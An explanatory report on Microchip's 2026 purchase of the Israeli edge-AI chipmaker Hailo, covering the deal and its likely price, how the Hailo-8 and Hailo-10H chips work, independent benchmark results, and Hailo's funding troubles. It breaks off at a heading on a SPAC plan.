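# Microchip's purchase of the Israeli AI chipmaker Hailo

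## What Microchip bought, and on what terms

Hailo is an Israeli company that designs chips that run artificial intelligence inside cameras, robots, cars and small computers. Microchip Technology, a far larger American chipmaker, agreed to buy it on 24 July 2026 and completed the purchase on 21 September. Neither company disclosed the price, but unnamed sources quoted in the Israeli press put it at tens of millions of dollars. Investors had once valued Hailo at more than $1 billion.

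### Edge AI and the chips that run it

Most current AI consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of stored numbers. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly running examples through the network. Inference means using the finished network to produce an answer, such as reporting that a picture shows a person to the left of a door. Training usually happens in a data centre. Much inference happens there too, with the device sending its data away and waiting for a reply. Edge AI instead runs inference on or near the device that collects the data.

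The plainest reason to run AI on the device is to avoid delay. Sending an image to a data centre and getting an answer back could plausibly take a tenth of a second, during which a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers a metre and a half. If the radio link drops, no answer comes. For fixed cameras, bandwidth matters more. A security camera that streams compressed video at 4 megabits a second sends about 43 gigabytes a day, while one that recognises people itself can send nothing until it detects someone. Footage that never leaves the camera is also harder to steal or misuse, which matters in a hospital or a home.

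CTech's *Microchip acquires Hailo after Israeli AI chip startup's dramatic fall* also lists lower power use as a benefit, but that gain is less clear-cut. A device that saves energy by not transmitting video has to use some to do the computation itself, often while running on a battery or sitting in a sealed case with no fan. Designers of edge chips therefore compete largely on how much computation a chip can do per watt.

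That work is mostly a huge amount of multiplication and addition. An ordinary processor does it slowly because it has to be able to do everything else too. An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks for a separate main processor. In a warehouse robot, for instance, the main processor sends an image to the accelerator, which returns the positions of the pallets and people in it, and the main processor uses those positions to steer. Engineers call the part of a chip built for this arithmetic a neural processing unit, or NPU. Manufacturers usually quote its speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), a theoretical peak at a stated numerical precision.

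A vision processor does all of a smart camera's processing on one chip. An image signal processor corrects the colour, noise and exposure of the raw data from the image sensor. The AI engine then looks for whatever the camera's maker wants to detect. A video encoder compresses the picture for storage or transmission, and a main processor runs the camera's software and coordinates the other parts. A camera maker that buys a vision processor needs no separate accelerator, but a company that already has a main processor it likes and wants only to add AI will prefer the accelerator.

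### The two companies

Orr Danon, Avi Baum, Hadar Zeitlin and Rami Feig founded Hailo in Tel Aviv in February 2017, according to *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo* by the chip-industry analyst Jon Peddie (2026). All four had served in an elite technology unit of the Israeli army, and Danon became chief executive. Hailo is fabless, meaning it designs chips and pays outside factories to make them, so Microchip acquired designs, software and people, but no factory.

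Microchip, of Chandler, Arizona, sells chips that control other machines. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists microcontrollers among its main products. These are small computers on a single chip, with a processor, memory and connections to other hardware. The company also sells analog chips, memory and FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after manufacture. Microchip's products go into washing machines, smart meters, motor controls, video surveillance systems and satellites. The company runs its own factories and also buys from outside ones.

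On its August earnings call, Microchip (2026) estimated that industrial customers accounted for 32.2% of sales in the June quarter, data centres 17.1%, aerospace and defence 16.7% and carmakers 15%. About half of its business goes through distributors. Microchip says on its *Investor Relations* pages that it has more than 100,000 customers.

### From talks to completion

On 15 July 2026, before either company had announced anything, the Israeli business paper Globes reported in *US chipmaker in advanced talks to buy Hailo* that a Nasdaq-listed American chipmaker was in advanced talks to acquire Hailo's activity for "just tens of millions of dollars". Globes did not name the buyer. Its anonymous sources expected the deal to be signed within two weeks.

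At that point Hailo wanted to sell its entire operations, but the parties were also considering a sale of only the intellectual property and some of the staff. The second option was riskier for companies already using the chips, because a buyer of intellectual property gets patents, circuit designs and code to use in its own future products and has no particular reason to keep the old chips in production. If production had stopped, camera makers with a Hailo chip on their circuit boards would have had to redesign them. Globes also reported that Israel's Ministry of Defence had taken part in efforts to keep Hailo's technology and engineers in the country, and that nobody yet knew whether the development centre would stay there.

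Nine days later, on 24 July, Microchip (2026) announced that it had signed a definitive agreement to acquire Hailo, subject to regulatory approvals and the usual closing conditions. It expected to complete the purchase towards the end of the quarter ending 30 September. Its description of the deal covered products, customers, software and a developer community, which suggests that it was buying the whole business rather than the stripped-down alternative. Microchip did not specify whether it was buying Hailo's shares or its assets, which determines which of Hailo's existing debts and obligations it would take on.

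Microchip completed the purchase on schedule. Peddie dates the completion to 21 September and quotes Steve Sanghi, Microchip's chief executive, as saying that Hailo "strengthens our ability to deliver complete, production-ready platforms". The Datatech Times reported it the next morning in *Microchip Technology completes acquisition of edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026), based on the company's announcement. The terms remained undisclosed.

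### What changed hands

Microchip named three chip families in July: the Hailo-8 and Hailo-10 accelerators and the Hailo-15 vision processors. All three were still in the online catalogue in November, two months after the purchase was completed.

| Family | Kind of chip | Versions in Hailo's catalogue, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hailo-8 | AI accelerator | Hailo-8 and the entry-level Hailo-8L, as bare chips or on plug-in modules; a larger "Century" card for PCs and servers |
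| Hailo-10 | AI accelerator | Hailo-10H, as a bare chip or on a plug-in module |
| Hailo-15 | Vision processor | Hailo-15L for mass-market cameras, Hailo-15H for high-end ones |

Microchip also mentioned "robotics processors". Hailo's catalogue has no product family by that name, but it lists robots and drones as uses for the existing chips.

The purchase includes Hailo's software, which customers need to make practical use of the chips. Before a network trained on ordinary computers can run on a Hailo chip, Hailo's Dataflow Compiler must translate it into a form that fits the chip's layout. A second program, HailoRT, then loads the network and passes data in and out while the device is running. Hailo also supplies a library of ready-made networks, called the Model Zoo, and a separate package for its vision processors with an operating system and camera functions.

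Microchip said the business came with more than 100 customers, but the number is less certain than its announcement suggests. Two days later Globes, in *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026), repeated that claim but referred in its own reporting to "dozens of customers", most of them in East Asia and especially in China. Peddie uses the higher number and places the customers mainly in industrial and automotive markets. According to Peddie, the first customer Hailo disclosed publicly was the computer maker HP, which has put Hailo-based cards into point-of-sale systems.

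These customer counts may measure different things. A chipmaker's customer can be a company that buys in volume or one that has only chosen the chip for a product still in development. The second case, known as a design win, brings sales only once the product ships. Microchip had the chance to examine Hailo's order book, but it also had an interest in the larger number, so neither count is a strong guide to income. Globes reported that Hailo had struggled to produce significant revenue, which is consistent with a long list of customers that buy little or have not yet shipped their products.

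Microchip put the developer community at more than 10,000 users, a figure that calls for similar caution. According to Peddie, 80% of them work with the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer popular with hobbyists and in classrooms, for which Hailo supplies plug-in accelerators. Some of these users design products for a living and may use the chip at work, but a hobbyist who buys one accelerator brings in far less revenue than a camera manufacturer that orders a hundred thousand.

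These users' immediate worry was whether their hardware would lose support. Hailo told them in its forum that it remained "fully committed" to the people building on its products. When one user asked about the Hailo-10H on a Raspberry Pi add-on board, Hailo replied that all products would continue to receive support and maintenance, but it didn't say for how long or give any details.

Globes put Hailo's staff at 110 at the time of the agreement, after earlier layoffs, and reported that industry sources expected most of them to move to Microchip, with Danon still in charge. Those sources also expected Microchip to set up a second Israeli development centre, in addition to the one it already has from the former PowerDsine business. All of this dates from July, so it doesn't show how many employees actually moved. For a fabless company, the staff may be the most important asset in the purchase,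 since chip designs age within a few years and the engineers who can produce the next one are hard to replace.

### The price

All public information about the price comes from anonymous sources. The first report, in Globes, is somewhat credible because its sources correctly described the buyer as a Nasdaq-listed American chipmaker and were right about the timing. But they were describing talks nine days before the signing, when the scope of the sale was still unsettled. Their figure of "tens of millions" of dollars could mean $20 million or $90 million. It is also unclear whether it includes any debts Microchip took over, or the bonuses that buyers of small technology companies often pay engineers to stay. After the signing, CTech cited industry estimates that the price was "only a fraction" of Hailo's earlier valuations, but gave no number.

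The best support for a low price comes from Delek Automotive, one of Hailo's largest backers. CTech reported that Delek had already announced it would write off most of its investment, which an investor expecting a good price would have no reason to do. This evidence is indirect, because what any one shareholder recovers depends on which lenders and other investors are paid first, but it makes a sale in the high hundreds of millions very hard to believe.

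Microchip said only that it did not expect the deal to have "a material impact" on its financial results. US securities law sets no fixed number for what counts as material. Roughly, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important, and accountants often start with 5% of profit before considering the circumstances.

The phrase also concerns Microchip's results, which are different from the price. A company that buys another records what it bought as assets rather than subtracting the price from that quarter's profit. It then charges some of these assets, such as chip designs and customer relationships, against profit gradually over their useful lives. It records anything it paid above the value of the identifiable assets as goodwill, which stays on the books unless its value falls. The purchase therefore affects Microchip's results through this gradual charge and through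 Hailo's sales and running costs.

These amounts are small for a company of Microchip's size. Microchip reported sales of $1.485 billion for the June quarter and net income for common shareholders of $202 million. Five per cent of that income is about $10 million. Assuming each of Hailo's 110 employees cost $250,000 a year, the payroll would be about $7 million a quarter before counting any revenue. Microchip's profit rose to $373.6 million in the September quarter, when the deal closed, so the payroll would be an even smaller share of it, based on the profit figure dpa-AFX reported in *Microchip Technology Inc. Q2 Income Climbs* (2026).

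The same arithmetic shows that readers can infer little about the price from the phrase. Suppose Microchip charged the entire cost against profit evenly over ten years, which overstates the effect because goodwill is exempt.

- At $50 million, the charge would be $1.25 million a quarter.
- At $300 million, it would be $7.5 million, still under the 5% mark and minor beside the $90 million that Microchip already charged in the June quarter for past acquisitions.
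- At $1 billion, it would be $25 million, or about 12% of June-quarter net income, and the company would have had trouble calling that immaterial.

So "not material" rules out a price anywhere near Hailo's old valuation, but it fits a price several times higher than the press figure as well as it fits the press figure itself. Investors had little reason to press for more detail. According to Microchip's annual report, the shares held by outside investors were worth about $34.0 billion in September 2025, and $50 million is about 0.15% of that.

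The best place to look for a firmer number is Microchip's quarterly report for the three months to 30 September. US accounting rules require a detailed note only for material acquisitions, so the report may not include one for Hailo. The cash-flow statement is more promising, because companies normally show there what they spent on acquisitions, net of any cash acquired. By Peddie's account, Hailo was Microchip's first acquisition since Sanghi returned as chief executive. The next was VORAGO Technologies, a maker of radiation-resistant microcontrollers. Microchip announced that deal only in October, as dpa-AFX reported in *Microchip Technology Acquires VORAGO Technologies For Undisclosed Sum* (2026). Any acquisition spending shown for the September quarter should therefore be almost entirely for Hailo, though Microchip may have included so small an amount in a line for other items.

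## How Hailo's chips work and how well they perform

Globes's sources called Hailo's technology excellent, even though the company was selling for a small fraction of its old valuation. Independent tests largely support that view of the Hailo-8, which runs common image-recognition networks quickly on a few watts as long as the network fits on the chip. Results are weaker for the newer Hailo-10H, which Hailo designed to run language models. In several tests, it generates text more slowly than the processor of the Raspberry Pi it plugs into.

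### Keeping data next to the arithmetic

A neural network multiplies and adds numbers in layers. Each layer has its own stored numbers, called weights, and passes its results to the next. Every multiplication requires bringing a weight and an input together, which takes energy. Moving a bit means charging or discharging a wire, and longer wires take more energy. The wires inside a multiplier circuit are very short, but a weight stored in a separate memory chip has to travel centimetres to reach the multiplier.

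In 2014, the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published widely used estimates of the energy these operations took on chips from a few years earlier. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers took about 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading eight bytes took about 10 picojoules from a small memory on the same chip and at least 1,300 from a separate memory chip. Fetching a one-byte weight from the separate chip therefore took roughly 800 times as much energy as multiplying by it. Newer chips use less energy for all of these operations, but reading from external memory still uses by far the most.

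ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, has 25.6 million weights. In *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0*, a comparison of edge chips by the Italian laboratory Covision Lab, Baltieri and Peruzzi (2026) measured a Hailo-8 running the network on 771 images a second. If the chip had to read every weight from external memory for every image, it would move about 20 gigabytes a second. At Horowitz's rates, that alone would take 3.2 watts, more than the 2.5 watts Hailo gives as the chip's typical total. Modern low-power memory would use several times less power, but still a noticeable share of that total.

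Data-centre chips get round the problem by processing many images together, so that they use each weight many times each time they fetch it. A camera that has to react in real time can't wait to collect a batch of images.

Hailo designed the Hailo-8 to work without external memory. Co-founder Avi Baum described its architecture in Vision Systems Design's *Deep learning chip enables efficient embedded device processing* as small blocks for computing, memory and control, spread across the chip. The memory blocks hold weights and intermediate results, the compute blocks do the arithmetic, and the control blocks manage the flow of data, according to a forum reply in *Difference between control and compute units*. Each layer of the neural network gets its own group of blocks, so its weights are stored next to the circuits that use them and its results travel only a short distance.

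The chip then works like an assembly line. While the second layer's blocks process one image, the first layer's blocks can start on the next. In Baltieri and Peruzzi's measurements, a single image took 5.02 milliseconds to pass through ResNet-50, so the chip would process only 199 images a second if it handled them one at a time. It processed 771 a second, so it must have been working on about four at once.

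### What the compiler does

For a Hailo chip, the Dataflow Compiler sets the layout on the developer's computer before the program runs, whereas an ordinary processor's hardware handles much of this while the program is running.

1. The developer supplies a trained network in a common file format such as ONNX, and the compiler reads its layers and the connections between them.
2. The compiler converts the weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, and a few layers to 4-bit ones. This rounding is called quantisation. To choose the scale for each layer, the compiler needs a sample of typical images, often about a thousand.
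3. It breaks each layer into the computing elements the layer needs and draws up a graph of the resources for the whole network, as a page in Hailo's *Style Guide* describes.
4. It assigns physical blocks to each layer and writes a binary file for the chip. RidgeRun's *Hailo Dataflow Compiler*, a guide by an engineering firm, describes the aim as the most images per second with a balanced use of resources.

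The layers of a neural network run on the chip like an assembly line, so the slowest layer limits the overall speed. Layers with more arithmetic need more compute blocks, and a poor division of blocks leaves much of the chip idle.

If a network is too big for the on-chip memory, the compiler cuts it into pieces, which Hailo calls contexts. The chip loads and runs them one at a time. This interrupts the assembly line and brings back the data traffic the design was supposed to avoid. Baltieri and Peruzzi saw the effect with ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50 with 1.7 times as many weights and not quite twice the arithmetic. The Hailo-8 dropped from 771 images a second on ResNet-50 to 112 on ResNet-101, while the Sakura II, an EdgeCortix accelerator with external memory, dropped only from 507 to 355.

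The Hailo-8 goes from fast to mediocre when a network is too large to fit on the chip. Hailo (2020) advertised that customers could chain several chips for more performance, but a camera maker would have to pay for each one.

### The product line

The figures below are Hailo's own ratings. According to *Details of Hailo AI Edge Accelerator Emerge* (Ward-Foxton, 2019), Hailo launched the Hailo-8 in May 2019, little more than two years after the company was founded.

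| Chip | Peak TOPS | Typical power | Memory | Intended use | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hailo-8 | 26 at 8-bit | 2.5 W | On the chip only | Vision in cameras, robots and industrial computers | May 2019 |
| Hailo-8L | 13 at 8-bit | 1.5 W | On the chip only | Cheaper vision products, hobbyist boards | 2023 |
| Hailo-15 | 7 (15L) to 20 (15H), no precision given at launch | Depends on the camera | External | Main chip of a smart camera | March 2023 |
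| Hailo-10H | 40 at 4-bit, 20 at 8-bit | 2.5 W | 4 or 8 GB on the module | Language models and vision | Mid-2025 |

Hailo's figures for typical power use vary between documents. The datasheet for its Hailo-10H module (Hailo, 2025) lists less than 2.5 watts for a typical workload and a maximum of 8.25 watts, while a separate Hailo product brief lists typical use at under 3.5 watts. An engineer designing a sealed case has to plan for the heaviest load the product will run.

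The TOPS column is even easier to misread, because a chip's rating depends on the size of the numbers it is multiplying. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so a circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers is much smaller. The Hailo-10H can do twice as many 4-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones, so it is rated at both 40 and 20 TOPS. At 8 bits, its peak is 23% lower than the Hailo-8's 26 TOPS, though someone comparing that 26 with the Hailo-10H's 4-bit rating of 40 would expect the newer chip to be about 50% faster.

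The 8-bit figure is mostly the relevant one for vision networks, because 4-bit weights can take only 16 values, and rounding every weight that coarsely tends to reduce accuracy too much. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs*, followed Hailo's recommended settings for three vision networks and used 4-bit weights in at most four layers. Raspberry Pi, which sells a Hailo-10H add-on board called the AI HAT+ 2, describes its vision performance as comparable to that of the earlier Hailo-8 board. The hardware reviewer Geerling (2026), in *Raspberry Pi's new AI HAT adds 8GB of RAM for local LLMs*, reversed the two figures, giving 40 for 8-bit arithmetic and 26 for 4-bit.

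### How much of the peak the chips reach

A peak rating assumes that every multiplier is busy all the time. Dividing it by the work one image requires gives a theoretical maximum to set against measured speed. For the Hailo-8 and ResNet-50:

- One image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 4.1 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, or 8.2 billion operations.
- 26 trillion operations a second divided by 8.2 billion gives a ceiling of about 3,170 images a second.
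- The 771 that Baltieri and Peruzzi measured is 24% of that ceiling.

For the Hailo-10H, the 8-bit ceiling is about 2,440 images a second. Hailo's own figure, from its datasheet, is 1,015, or 42% of that, and is probably for an easier version of the network. Baltieri and Peruzzi found that their Hailo-8 results for ResNet-50 differed from Hailo's published ones. They suspected, but couldn't fully confirm, that Hailo had used a variant with less arithmetic in its early layers.

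The Hailo chip used 24% of its peak, more than the other edge chips in the same test. The last column of this table shows this percentage for each of them.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit TOPS | ResNet-50 images per second | Time per image | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hailo-8 | 26 | 771 | 5.0 ms | 24% |
| Qualcomm IQ-9075 | 50 or 100, depending on the version | 1,148 | 0.9 ms | 19% or 9% |
| Qualcomm QCS6490 | 12 | 238 | 3.3 ms | 16% |
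| Qualcomm QCS8550 | 48 | 690 | 2.3 ms | 12% |
| EdgeCortix Sakura II | 60 | 507 | 1.9 ms | 7% |
| Axelera Metis | 214 | 516 | 2.9 ms | 2% |

The Metis is rated as eight times as powerful as the Hailo-8, but it processed a third fewer images. The comparison somewhat favors Hailo, because the Hailo-8 had about four images in progress at once while the Sakura II handled them one by one. The time taken to process each image matters more for a robot that needs each result as soon as possible, and the Hailo-8 was the slowest by that measure.

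Baltieri and Peruzzi also report very high speeds for the Hailo-8 on six simultaneous streams, including 4,625 images a second on ResNet-50. That figure can't be right, because it would require 38 trillion operations a second and the chip's peak is 26 trillion. The single-stream speeds they report don't exceed that peak.

Competing chip designers also argue that the important measure is how much of its peak throughput a chip can use. Hailo's design is a good way to raise that share, but there are others. *eIQ Neutron* (2025), a paper by the designers of another NPU, reports an average speed-up of 1.8 times over a leading embedded NPU with the same TOPS and memory.

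### Independent tests on images

The most careful comparison comes from Jo and colleagues at Chonnam National University and a Korean government research institute. They plugged a Hailo-8, a Hailo-10H and a DX-M1, a similarly rated accelerator from the Korean company DeepX, into the same small Nvidia computer, which served only as the host. Using the software each manufacturer recommends, they ran the same 5,000 images through each chip one at a time and timed the whole job, from loading an image to the final answer.

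On object detection, the Hailo-8 took 28 milliseconds per image, the Hailo-10H 34 and the DX-M1 54. On pose estimation, which locates people's joints, they took 22, 33 and 55 milliseconds. The DX-M1 was fastest only on ResNet-50, at 7.2 milliseconds, compared with 8.8 for the Hailo-8 and 9.7 for the Hailo-10H. The seven-year-old Hailo-8 was faster than its successor in all three tests, which is consistent with their 8-bit ratings.

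Accuracy is the Hailo chips' weak point. On ResNet-50, every chip in the study stayed within two percentage points of the original network. On pose estimation, the original network scored 59 on a scale of 0 to 100. The two Hailo chips scored between 48 and 52, depending on the settings, while the DX-M1 and a fourth chip, Mobilint's Regulus, scored between 56 and 59. Hailo also lost somewhat more on object detection, scoring 39 to 43 against the original network's 45, while the other two scored 43 to 45. This may not matter much for a product that counts people, but it might for one that judges whether a worker is lifting safely, and the maker of such a product would have to weigh Hailo's speed against the errors.

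There is little independent evidence on how much power Hailo's chips use for vision. Jo and colleagues left power out because they couldn't measure it consistently across the platforms. *Energy-Efficient Fast Object Detection on Edge Devices for IoT Systems* (2026) gives energy totals for the Hailo-8 that range from 67 to 10,880 joules per task, without a clear basis for converting them into energy per image. Rated power still allows a rough comparison with a large graphics chip. Baltieri and Peruzzi measured 2,844 ResNet-50 images a second on an Nvidia RTX A5000, a workstation card rated at 230 watts. That is about 12 images per joule, compared with about 308 for a Hailo-8 at its typical 2.5 watts. Even if the Hailo-8 drew twice that power, it would be more than ten times as efficient as the A5000, excluding the power used by the host computer that both need.

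Based on specifications alone, the Hailo-8 offers about five times as much peak computation per watt as Google's Coral, an older low-power accelerator. *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* (2026) lists Coral at 4 TOPS and 2 watts.

None of the vision tests in these studies compared a Hailo chip with the graphics processor of an Nvidia Jetson, the small computer that robot makers often choose instead, on the same network. None included a Hailo-15 either. The studies used the Hailo-8L as a component but did not test it. The prototype in *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) uses one on a Raspberry Pi 5 to detect objects in a camera feed of up to 30 images a second. Its designers chose the Hailo-8L over the AI circuitry in the camera's sensor because the Hailo-8L could run larger networks.

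### Why language models are harder

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate each token, the chip has to run the entire network, which means reading nearly all its weights. Even a small language model has more than a billion weights, far too many for on-chip memory, so Hailo gave the Hailo-10H external memory. When the chip runs language models, it therefore loses the main advantage of the Hailo-8, and its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second.

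A reply on Hailo's forum to XUBIN_GUO, in *What is the bandwidth between Hailo-10H and DDR4?*, gives the necessary numbers, and the memory speed matches the one in UP Board's *Immersive generative AI experience on the edge*, a board maker's specification. For Qwen2 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the calculation is:

- The memory makes up to 4,266 million transfers a second of 4 bytes each, or about 17 gigabytes a second.
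- At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the model takes up 0.75 gigabytes.
- 17 divided by 0.75 gives a ceiling of about 23 tokens a second.

The TOPS rating hardly affects how fast the chip generates tokens. Each token takes about 3 billion operations, so even 23 tokens a second would use less than 0.2% of the advertised 40 trillion operations a second. A chip with twice the TOPS and the same memory would be no faster. The 4-bit format helps because the chip reads half as much data as it would at 8 bits, where the ceiling would be 11 tokens a second.

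Hailo's datasheet gives 11 tokens a second for this model, at 2.2 watts for the module. Most outside testers got less. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.9 tokens a second, with almost no variation, over twenty consecutive runs of the closely related Qwen2.5 1.5B on a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H. It also cites Hailo's own published figure of 6.82 for that model. At this speed, a 500-token reply takes 72 seconds. An iPhone 16 Pro ran the same model at 23.7 tokens a second, even after heat had slowed it down.

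*Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same Raspberry Pi combination and on a Jetson Orin Nano. *Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two systems and reported a far higher speed for the Hailo-10H than any other test. It also cites an earlier test by Le and Durmaz Incel.

| Test | Model | Hailo-10H, tokens per second | Share of the 23-token ceiling | Alternative in the same test |
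|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hailo's datasheet | Qwen2 1.5B | 11 | 49% | None |
| Tummalapalli and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.9 | 30% | iPhone 16 Pro: 23.7 |
| Renney and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 6.3 | 28% | Jetson Orin Nano: 9.1 |
| Le and Durmaz Incel | Qwen2 1.5B | 7.8 | 34% | Raspberry Pi 5 alone: 12.7 |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | 22.3 | 98% | Raspberry Pi 5 alone: 8.1 |

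The speed Liao and colleagues report is hard to accept because it would require the memory to run at 98% of its theoretical maximum. Real use falls short of that maximum, according to the forum reply that gave the figure. Their figures for energy per token depend on the reported speed, so they need confirmation too.

Tummalapalli and colleagues attribute the low speed they measured to memory bandwidth, but that can only be part of the explanation, because 6.9 tokens a second uses less than a third of the memory's theoretical bandwidth. They also mention that the Raspberry Pi's processor handles some of the work and that each token requires extra communication between the two chips. Renney and colleagues' results suggest that software matters a great deal. The Hailo-10H ran one of the Instruct and Coder versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B at 6.3 tokens a second and the other at 2.1, although both have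 the same size and structure. Better software could therefore make the chip considerably faster, up to its memory's limit. The Jetson has much more room to improve because its memory is six times as fast.

It isn't clear that the Hailo-10H runs language models faster than a Raspberry Pi's own processor. Le and Durmaz Incel found the Pi's processor faster, as did a test that Liao and colleagues cite, with 9.7 tokens a second against 7.1. The Raspberry Pi PCIe Database's *Raspberry Pi AI HAT+ 2* page also describes the Hailo-10H as a little slower for most language models. Renney and colleagues found the Hailo chip faster, with energy savings of about 10 to 40 times, but they measured only 0.3 tokens a second on the Pi's processor. Others got 8 to 13 from it with similar models, so their baseline was probably flawed.

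The Hailo-10H does better on power. Renney and colleagues measured about 6 watts for the whole Raspberry Pi system, against 12 to 13 watts for the Jetson. Liao and colleagues also measured 6 watts, about 2 watts above the system's idle level, which fits Hailo's claim of 2.2 watts for the module. Tummalapalli and colleagues reported only 1.87 watts for the whole system, which can't be correct because they also put its idle power at about 3.5 watts.

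The Hailo-10H also frees the main processor for other work. In Liao and colleagues' test, a demanding program running alongside the language model kept 95% of its normal speed when the Hailo-10H did the AI work, and 52% when the Pi's processor did. The Pi's processor also overheated and slowed down after about 15 minutes, while the system with the Hailo-10H stayed about 30 degrees cooler. This could help a home robot that must steer while it interprets a command, even if the text arrives no faster.

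Raspberry Pi makes a different case for the board, which is that it should help most when the model has to read a long input before giving a short answer. This makes sense in principle, because computation rather than memory limits how fast the model reads the input. Liao and colleagues found that the Hailo-10H was slower with short prompts of about 125 tokens, taking 1.4 seconds to start answering compared with 0.8 for the Pi's processor. When the prompt included an image, which added about 1,200 tokens, the Hailo-10H was slightly faster, at 2.3 seconds compared with 2.7.

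### Using the software

Baltieri and Peruzzi tried several manufacturers' development tools and describe Hailo's compiler and runtime as notably well designed. They found the tools from Qualcomm, a much larger company, usable but fragmented across several generations.

Good tools can't make up for operations that the chip doesn't support. Four of Baltieri and Peruzzi's twelve test networks failed to compile for the Hailo-8: ConvNeXt-Tiny, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV3-Small and Tiny-ViT-5M. The Sakura II also failed on four and the Metis on six, while the Nvidia card ran all twelve and Qualcomm's chips nearly all. A developer can often replace an unsupported operation with a similar one, but may then have to retrain the network and recheck its accuracy. Unsupported operations become more likely as designers move to kinds of network that didn't exist when Hailo designed the chip.

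Networks that do compile can still need a lot of tuning. With basic settings, Jo and colleagues' object detector took 59 milliseconds per image on the Hailo-8 and 125 on the Hailo-10H. Hailo's recommended settings and processing software cut these times to 28 and 34 milliseconds, but a developer with an unusual network may have no ready-made settings to use.

Moving to a newer Hailo chip also takes some work. Raspberry Pi told a reader that existing applications should run on the Hailo-10H board, but that each network would need a new file compiled for that chip.

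## Hailo's funding, from a $1.2 billion valuation to the sale

Hailo raised about $340 million between 2017 and 2024 to develop these chips and their software. By January 2026 it was borrowing from a shareholder at about 20% annual interest, and in July it agreed to a sale that the Israeli press put at tens of millions of dollars. Hailo was private and didn't have to publish accounts, so the best public evidence of its decline comes from Delek Automotive Systems, an Israeli importer of Mazda, Ford and BMW cars that owned 12.1% of Hailo. Delek's shares trade in Tel Aviv, so it had to report regularly what it thought the stake was worth.

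### Raising the money

Delek began investing in Hailo the year the company was founded. By June 2021 it had invested $34.5 million and owned 12% of Hailo, according to *The entrepreneur with an eye for autotech unicorns* (Sternlicht, 2021). The total included $18 million in a round that was still open. That round made Hailo a "unicorn", a private company valued at $1 billion or more.

Sternlicht expected the round to raise $110 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. Later reports, including CTech's *Cash-strapped AI chip startup Hailo sees valuation halved to under $500 million* (2026), give $136 million at about $1 billion, so more investors probably joined before it closed. At $1.1 billion, 12% of Hailo would have been worth $132 million, almost four times what Delek had paid. Sternlicht estimated Delek's profit much more cautiously, at $17 million or more.

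In April 2024, Hailo raised another $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion. Evertiq's *AI chip specialist Hailo raises $120m* names investors who are mostly Israeli families, financial firms and car importers. They include the Zisapel family, the businessman Alfred Akirov, Poalim Equity, the investment platform OurCrowd, Delek, and Delek's chief executive, Gil Agmon, who invested personally. Globes also lists the Japanese electronics company NEC and the Swiss automation company ABB among Hailo's backers over the years.

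The 2024 valuation was a smaller increase than it looks. Valuations announced after a funding round usually include the new money. If this one did, investors valued the existing business at $1.08 billion, hardly more than in 2021, although Hailo had spent three more years and a good part of $136 million on it. The new investors would have bought 10% of the company. The valuation applies the price of their shares to all the others, though nobody had offered to buy those at that price.

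Evertiq puts the total Hailo raised at more than $340 million, and CTech's *AI chip unicorn Hailo to lay off nearly 10% of staff* puts it at $344 million, which is probably the same total with less rounding. Subtracting the two large rounds from $344 million leaves about $88 million raised before 2021. After the sale agreement, Globes reported more than $350 million. It didn't explain the figure, but it may have included the $12 million that Hailo borrowed in 2026, which would bring the total to $356 million.

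### The January layoffs and the emergency loan

On 8 January 2026, Globes' *Hailo cuts 10% of workforce* reported that Hailo was laying off about 30 of its 300 employees. CTech put the number at just under 30, out of more than 300. Hailo said it was moving into robotics and "physical AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world, and cutting back where customers were adopting the technology more slowly. It said the layoffs were unrelated to its fundraising, denied that financial distress was behind them, and said it expected to raise "significant capital".

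That account looks doubtful in light of what Delek disclosed at the end of March. It had lent Hailo $9 million in January, at 1.5% interest a month. CTech reported that the rate could rise to 3% a month if Hailo had no "liquidity event" within a year, meaning a sale or stock market listing that let investors turn their shares into money. If unpaid interest is added to the debt each month, the yearly rates are:

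- At 1.5% a month, 1.015 multiplied by itself twelve times is 1.196, or about 20% a year.
- At 3% a month, 1.03 multiplied by itself twelve times is 1.426, or about 43% a year.

Without compounding, the annual rates would be 18% and 36%. A company with other ways to raise money probably wouldn't accept either. By the time Microchip completed the purchase on 21 September, the debt to Delek would have grown from $9 million to $10.1 million after about eight months of compounding. The higher rate presumably never applied, since the sale came within the year.

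Globes' *Hailo lays off 50% of workforce* (2026) describes a $12 million emergency loan from "interested parties". In Israeli securities law, that term covers large shareholders, directors and chief executives. Delek most likely lent $9 million and other insiders lent the remaining $3 million, though neither newspaper reported this breakdown.

Even a $12 million loan would have covered only about two months of payroll, assuming each of the roughly 270 remaining employees cost $250,000 a year, or $5.6 million a month in total. On the same assumption, the January layoffs would have saved only about $600,000 a month. Hailo would have had some revenue and perhaps some cash left, but it needed a much larger sum within months.

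### The SPAC plan

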